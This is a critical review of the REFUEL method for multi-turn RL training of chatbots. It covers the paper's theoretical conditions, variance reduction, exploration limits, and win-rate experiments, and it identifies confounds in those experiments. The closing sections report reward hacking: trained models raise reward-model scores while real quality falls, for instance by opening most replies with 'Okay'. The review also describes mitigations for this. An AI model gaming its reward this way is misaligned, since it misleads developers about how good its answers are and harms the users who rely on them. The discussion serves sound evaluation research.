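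Proposition 1 in the paper establishes that the NPG condition implies REFUEL's. Proposition 2 provides a case where REFUEL's condition holds and the other fails. There is a single turn with two possible replies, both with reward 1. Their features are $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and the policy picks either with probability one half. A weighted sum that gives the value $a$ to one reply must give $-a$ to the other, so the mean squared error of the fit is

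$$\tfrac12(1-a)^2+\tfrac12(1+a)^2=1+a^2,$$

which is never less than 1. The difference between the rewards is 0, and $a=0$ fits it exactly.

The example shows that the two conditions differ, but not that the two algorithms behave differently. With $a=0$, the error of 1 undermines the guarantee for a method that fits Q-values, but the method still leaves the policy unchanged, which is correct when both replies are equally good.

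Fitting advantages removes the state's average value, but Gao and colleagues point out that this fixes $g(s)$ at $V(s)$, while REFUEL can use whichever $g$ fits best. For example, two equally likely replies might have features 1 and 0 and rewards 1 and 0, respectively. Their advantages are then ½ and −½. A model that predicts a multiple of the feature always predicts 0 for the second reply, so its best fit to the advantages has a mean squared error of 1/8. The same model can fit the difference in reward exactly, because the rewards and the features both differ by 1.

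But NPG, as Agarwal and colleagues define it, centers the features before fitting the advantages, subtracting their average under the current policy in each state. In the last example, the centered features are ½ and −½, which match the advantages perfectly. For log-linear policies in general, NPG's fitting error equals REFUEL's $\varepsilon_\Pi$. For a given $w$, the best choice of $g(s)$ is the policy's average of $Q-w^\top\phi$ in that state, and subtracting this average turns Q-values into advantages and features into centered features.

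The condition with uncentered features belongs to a variant that Agarwal and colleagues call Q-NPG. REFUEL's condition is weaker than Q-NPG's, and weaker than requiring raw features to fit the advantages, but for log-linear policies it is no weaker than the condition for NPG itself. REFUEL's practical advantage is more convincing, because it gets the effect of centering from a subtraction, while NPG has to invert a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the network, or approximate the inverse. Gao and colleagues consider this unworkable for modern generative models.

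### The second reply as a baseline

Subtraction also affects the noise in the update. Suppose replies to an easy request receive rewards around 0.9 and replies to a hard one receive around 0.3. A method that reinforces each reply in proportion to its raw reward raises the probability of nearly every reply it samples for the easy request, and these increases take many samples to cancel out. The usual solution is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the reward a typical reply would have received.

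Gao and colleagues show in their Claim 1 that REFUEL has such a baseline built in. They replace the policy's log-probabilities by a linear approximation around the current weights and solve the regression for $N$ pairs. With $u_n$ and $u'_n$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities in pair $n$, the smallest change of weights that solves it is

$$\delta^*=\eta\,\hat F^{\dagger}\,\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Bigl(u_n\,(Q_n-Q'_n)+u'_n\,(Q'_n-Q_n)\Bigr).$$

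Each reply's Q-value is the baseline for the other reply. The matrix $\hat F$ is an unbiased estimate of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy's probabilities change with each change in the weights. Multiplying by its pseudo-inverse, $\hat F^{\dagger}$, rescales the step as in NPG.

Without that factor, the sum is the update of RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a simple policy-gradient method that samples several replies to a prompt and uses the average reward of the other replies as the baseline for each. With two replies, the baseline for each is the other's reward. Gao and colleagues say the Fisher matrix makes REFUEL better than RLOO.

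However, the training code never computes the Fisher matrix. At the start of an iteration, the log ratios are all zero, and the gradient of REFUEL's loss points in the same direction as that of two-reply RLOO. The methods differ only in later updates, because REFUEL stops pushing the two replies' probabilities apart once the log ratio matches the difference in reward. How closely the resulting update resembles a Fisher-scaled step depends on how nearly the optimizer solves the regression.

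Claim 1 also uses exact Q-values. In training, the baseline is the score of a single rollout, which is also noisy, so the difference between a pair's scores has the combined variance of both rollouts. Subtracting the baseline still reduces variance when scores vary more with the difficulty of the request than with chance differences between the two continuations. Gao and colleagues do not calculate how much it reduces variance.

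### Exploration, rewards and users

Theorem 1 compares REFUEL with policies that the training data cover, and the best possible policy may not be among them. If the starting model never asks a clarifying question, no pair will contain one, and REFUEL cannot learn that asking would have led to a higher reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that policy-gradient methods "cannot do strategic exploration" and that one should not in general expect a globally optimal policy.

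Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that this limit applies beyond REFUEL. They construct problems that work like a combination lock, where reward comes only after $H$ correct choices in a row. The learner almost never sees the same observation twice, so it can't tell whether it has already made a wrong choice. The policy class is complete, and some distribution of starting points would make learning easy, but the learner doesn't have it. The number of samples needed to get close to the best policy still grows exponentially with $H$, even if the learner can try any action in any state. REFUEL has less freedom, since it can only reset to transcripts that have already occurred. This result is consistent with Theorem 1 because the theorem's coverage coefficients would be exponentially large in such a problem.

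$J$ is the average score that the reward model gives to conversations with the user in the training loop. If the reward model overrates long or flattering answers, a policy that writes them has a high $J$ and counts as a success under the theorem. The result is also limited to the user in the training loop, which may be simulated. The user's probabilities cancel in $C_s$ only because both policies talk to the same user. If real people replace a simulator, the ratio between the real and simulated users' message probabilities does not cancel, and Theorem 1 does not bound it.

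## Did REFUEL beat the alternatives in experiments?

Gao and colleagues tested REFUEL in 2024 on open models released that year. REFUEL had a higher average win rate than every other training method they tried, both with a simulated user and with stored user questions. Its lead over the best alternative was usually two or three percentage points, small enough that chance could account for much of it.

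### Conversations with a simulated user

The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-it, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta. Opening messages came from UltraInteract, a dataset of mostly reasoning problems. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-it, simulated the user, and ArmoRM, an existing reward model, scored the finished conversations.

Each trained model held five-turn conversations with the same simulated user, starting from 500 opening messages. GPT-4 compared each conversation with one that the untrained Llama-3-8B-it had held from the same opening. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model, so 50 percent means no improvement. Each turn has its own win rate. GPT-4 was told to compare whole dialogues, so the figure for turn 3 presumably covers the first three turns together.

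The rival methods drew their training data in four ways:

- **LT-OFFLINE** takes a stored conversation and trains only the last reply, using two stored versions of it.
- **LT-MIXED** also starts from a stored conversation, but the model writes two new versions of the last reply.
- **LT-ONLINE** has the model and the simulated user produce the whole conversation, then trains only the last reply.
- **MT-MIXED** takes a stored conversation, picks any turn, and plays two new replies to the end as REFUEL does.

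Gao and colleagues combined each scheme with three losses: REBEL, DPO and the policy-gradient method RLOO. These are the main win rates, in percent:

| Model or method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, iteration 2 | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| REFUEL, iteration 1 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 56.2 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| REBEL-LT-ONLINE | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
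| REBEL-MT-MIXED | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL-LT-MIXED | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL-LT-OFFLINE | 51.6 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| DPO-LT-ONLINE | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO-MT-MIXED | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| RLOO-MT-MIXED | 56.2 | 49.8 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 47.8 | 50.2 |
| RLOO-LT-ONLINE | 46.2 | 50.0 | 48.4 | 49.2 | 46.2 | 48.0 |
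| Llama-3.1-8B-it, not trained further | 57.8 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-it, not trained further | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

REFUEL led the other training methods only from turn 3 onward. LT-OFFLINE made the model worse, as GPT-4 preferred the untrained model's conversations on average with all three loss functions.

The paper claims that an 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL outperforms Llama-3.1-70B-it in long dialogues. The smaller model's win rate is 4.2 points higher at turn 4 and 3.2 points higher at turn 5, but the larger model is well ahead over the whole conversation. Neither lead is conclusive. With 500 comparisons, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3.2 points if their errors are independent. It is probably somewhat smaller here, because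 all the models started from the same openings. The REFUEL model had also trained with this simulated user and the 70B model had not, although the simulated user was in effect a copy of the 70B model.

REFUEL's advantage looks smaller next to Llama-3.1-8B-it, Meta's next release of the model that Gao and colleagues trained. Without any further training, the newer model beats every baseline on average and comes within 1.2 points of REFUEL.

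### Which change helped?

Gao and colleagues credit REFUEL's results to training the model on conversations it produced itself, which removes covariate shift, and to accounting for what happens after a reply. REFUEL uses the REBEL loss, so the REBEL baselines show what happens when only one of these features is present.

| Average win rate | Trains the last reply | Trains a reply at any turn |
|---|---|---|
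| Stored transcripts | 51.5 (LT-MIXED) | 54.2 (MT-MIXED) |
| The model's own transcripts | 54.2 (LT-ONLINE) | 56.6 (REFUEL) |

Each change adds 2.4 to 2.7 points, with or without the other. Both changes also helped DPO and RLOO when applied to LT-MIXED, so the gains are less likely to be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues go further and say that methods using the model's own transcripts "consistently outperform" those using stored ones, even when the stored-transcript methods train on every turn. With the REBEL loss, LT-ONLINE beats MT-MIXED by less than a tenth of a point, but with RLOO, MT-MIXED leads by 2.2 points. They also say that the baselines get worse as conversations go on while REFUEL gets better, but REBEL-LT-ONLINE, one of those baselines, ends higher than it began.

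A more serious problem is that the schemes differ in the length of their training conversations. Stored UltraInteract dialogues are mostly short, while the simulator produced equal numbers of each length from one turn to five. In MT-MIXED's training data, 54 percent of conversations have one turn and 3 percent have five. In REFUEL's, each of these lengths makes up about 20 percent.

REFUEL and MT-MIXED do the same thing in a one-turn conversation, because there are no earlier replies that could come from the wrong source and no later ones to plan for. About 72 percent of MT-MIXED's training pairs concern an opening reply, including those from longer conversations where the randomly chosen turn is the first, compared with 46 percent of REFUEL's. Some of REFUEL's advantage at later turns may therefore come from more training on them. The results for REBEL-LT-MIXED fit this explanation: over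 half of its training conversations had one turn, and it has the highest win rate of any trained method at turn 1 but falls below 50 percent by turn 4.

LT-ONLINE is the better comparison because it uses the same simulator and the same mix of lengths as REFUEL. REFUEL ties with REBEL-LT-ONLINE at turn 1, then leads by 1.8, 4.6, 4.8 and 0.8 points at turns 2 through 5. The small lead at turn 5 makes sense, since the fifth reply is the trained one in 20 percent of LT-ONLINE's pairs but only about 4 percent of REFUEL's. This comparison is the best evidence from the simulator that later consequences matter, though even here the step sizes differed, as REBEL-LT-ONLINE used an η of 1,000, at least ten times REFUEL's.

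Gao and colleagues tried to correct for conversation length by weighting each method's win rates by the mix of lengths in its own training data. This shrinks REFUEL's lead over REBEL-MT-MIXED from 2.5 points to 0.7, but it compares the two methods on different mixtures of turns. With MT-MIXED's weights applied to both, REFUEL scores 55.5 and REBEL-MT-MIXED 55.9. The better method therefore depends on how long the conversations are, and REFUEL offers no measurable benefit for a service where most people ask one question and leave.

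Gao and colleagues ruled out critics because of the memory a critic requires, so they did not compare REFUEL with any method that uses one, such as ArCHer.

### Conversations with questions fixed in advance

The other experiment took the user's messages from stored conversations instead of simulating a user, so they stayed the same whatever the chatbot said. The chatbot still wrote all of its own replies. The conversations came from UltraInteract again and from Anthropic HH, whose questions come from people. Gao and colleagues used a different reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, and trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-it. GPT-4 again compared 500 test conversations with the untrained model's, this time judging each dialogue as a whole.

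| Dataset | Method | Win rate (%) | Reward score | KL from starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | REBEL-LT-MIXED | 79.6 | −4.79 | 17 |
| | REBEL-LT-ONLINE | 80.2 | −4.75 | 16 |
| | REBEL-MT-MIXED | 78.6 | −5.03 | 17 |
| | REFUEL | 82.8 | −4.68 | 18 |
| UltraInteract | REBEL-LT-MIXED | 70.4 | 0.93 | 122 |
| | REBEL-LT-ONLINE | 73.4 | 0.82 | 63 |
| | REBEL-MT-MIXED | 34.4 | −0.25 | 61 |
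| | REFUEL | 79.6 | 0.87 | 93 |

On Anthropic HH, REFUEL led LT-ONLINE by 2.6 points, about one standard error of the difference. On UltraInteract it led by 6.2 points, more than two standard errors, which is the paper's clearest lead over the best baseline in any comparison.

The lead is surprisingly large, though, because about 59 percent of these UltraInteract dialogues have a single turn, where all four methods in the table generate the same kind of training data. If the test dialogues have the same mix and REFUEL is no better on single-turn ones, it must lead by about 15 points on the rest. That difference may be real, but the paper reports no repeated training runs to show how much such results vary by chance.

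Here every method draws on the same stored questions, so conversation length no longer distorts the comparison between stored transcripts and those the model writes itself. With REBEL, LT-ONLINE beats LT-MIXED by 0.6 and 3.0 points on the two datasets, and the gaps with RLOO are almost the same. The differences are small, but they all favor LT-ONLINE, and they support the covariate shift argument better than the comparison with MT-MIXED in the simulator does.

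MT-MIXED's collapse on UltraInteract remains unexplained. GPT-4 preferred the untrained model about two times out of three, and the RLOO version did equally badly, with a win rate of 33.3 percent. Since two different losses failed in the same way, the problem is probably in how MT-MIXED generated its data or in the code that generated it. The reward scores are also by far the lowest, so training failed even on the measure it was supposed to improve. The same scheme did reasonably well on UltraInteract prompts with a simulated user. REFUEL's 45-point lead over MT-MIXED in the failed runs is therefore poor evidence about the value of self-written transcripts.

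Gao and colleagues judge methods partly by how much reward they gain for a given KL divergence from the starting model. They note that REFUEL nearly matches LT-MIXED's reward on UltraInteract while staying much closer to the starting model. The tradeoff is less favorable compared with LT-ONLINE, because REFUEL gains 0.05 in reward but moves about 50% farther from the starting model.

REFUEL also learns more slowly than LT-MIXED at first but overtakes it later in training. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because REFUEL spreads its early training over all the turns.

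### Preferred answers and correct answers

GPT-4 judged the UltraInteract dialogues without an answer key. Its instructions were to pick the dialogue that produced the best outputs "from a human perspective". Many of the problems have a single right answer, but Gao and colleagues report no accuracy figures.

An example in the appendix shows why that matters. The user wants to cover a floor measuring 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm with the fewest equal square tiles. For the tiles to fit exactly, their side in centimeters must divide both 847 and 777. The largest such number is 7, so the floor takes 121 rows of 111 tiles, or 13,431 tiles.

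None of the five models shown gets this answer. The REFUEL model misreads 7 m 77 cm as 877 cm, chooses a tile almost as big as the room, and answers 933. The untrained model answers 840. Llama-3.1-70B-it starts with the right method and finds the common factor 7, but then chooses 77 cm tiles and answers 111. REBEL-MT-MIXED first answers 9, then changes this to 1,287 when the simulated user objects. It works out the common factor only in its last reply, and draws the wrong conclusion from it.

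Gao and colleagues include the example to show that REFUEL's replies are the most concise and build on earlier turns without redundant calculation. They do, but the model gets the floor area wrong and reuses that figure for every tile size the user asks about afterwards. Recalculating the area at each turn would at least have given the model a chance to read the measurements correctly.

In another of the paper's sample conversations, the REFUEL model contradicts itself, a failure that training on whole conversations ought to help prevent. The model correctly works out from the figures in the problem that New York has 1.4 million people. One turn later it gives the number "as calculated earlier" as 14 million, and it repeats that in the following reply. The simulated user doesn't notice and goes on to ask about growth rates.

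These two conversations show that a model can have a high win rate on reasoning problems and still make basic mistakes in arithmetic and recall. They are too few to show how often such mistakes occur, or whether they are more common with REFUEL than with other methods.

### How realistic is the simulated user?

In the tiling conversations, the simulated user asks the 70B model about the pros and cons of converting meters to centimeters, and asks the untrained 8B model for a more systematic way to find alternative tile sizes. Someone actually tiling a floor would be more likely to ask whether the answer was right.

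A more basic problem is that the simulator's instructions say to "state only the question". If the chatbot asks which country's tax form the user means, a simulator that follows its instructions has to reply with another question instead of "Canada". The stored messages in the other experiment don't contain answers either, because people wrote them in response to different replies. Clarifying questions are the standard example of a reply that helps later in a conversation, yet neither experiment gave them much chance to help. REFUEL might do better with users who can answer them, but these results provide no evidence of that.

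Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may not capture how people reason and decide. They propose training with people in the loop and testing on the multi-turn version of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. They also note that their experiments stopped at five turns, although the method can in theory handle longer conversations.

*CollabLLM*, by Wu, Galley and colleagues, also uses simulated conversations to estimate a reply's long-term contribution, to try to stop chatbots from responding passively to ambiguous requests. REFUEL still lacks a direct test in which real people hold open-ended conversations with the trained model and with its rivals.

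### When the reward keeps rising and quality falls

A policy can also learn to exploit its reward model, raising the score without giving better answers. Multi-turn training might make this harder. An opening phrase that the reward model scores highly can look fine in a single reply, but a reward model that evaluates the whole conversation could penalize a chatbot for repeating it.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with a chatbot for clinical counseling (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*). Their reward model was trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists. When they trained a Qwen3.5 model on single replies, its reward rose steadily, but its score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental-health conversations, rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60 percent of its replies began with "Okay".

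They then had the model hold conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient. The reward model scored each reply based on the conversation so far, and training used the average score. MindEval scores again improved at first, then declined as the reward kept rising.

Baldo and colleagues tested a different method from REFUEL. Theirs gave all the replies in a conversation the same credit, whereas REFUEL compares two continuations from a single turn. But REFUEL depends on its reward model just as much as their method does.

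The problem may already show in Gao and colleagues' UltraInteract results, where REBEL-LT-MIXED has the highest reward score and moved furthest from the starting model, but LT-ONLINE and REFUEL both have higher win rates with GPT-4 as judge. The researchers had set the penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero in that experiment. REFUEL also moved a long way, and without win rates from an independent judge, they could not have told whether its higher reward reflected better responses.

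Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model by adding about 15,000 training pairs that targeted the habits they had discovered. The policy learned to exploit mostly different ones, and quality declined again. They got better results by having another language model inspect conversations during training and write penalties for new habits as they appeared. With those penalties, MindEval scores stayed high in multi-turn training as well.
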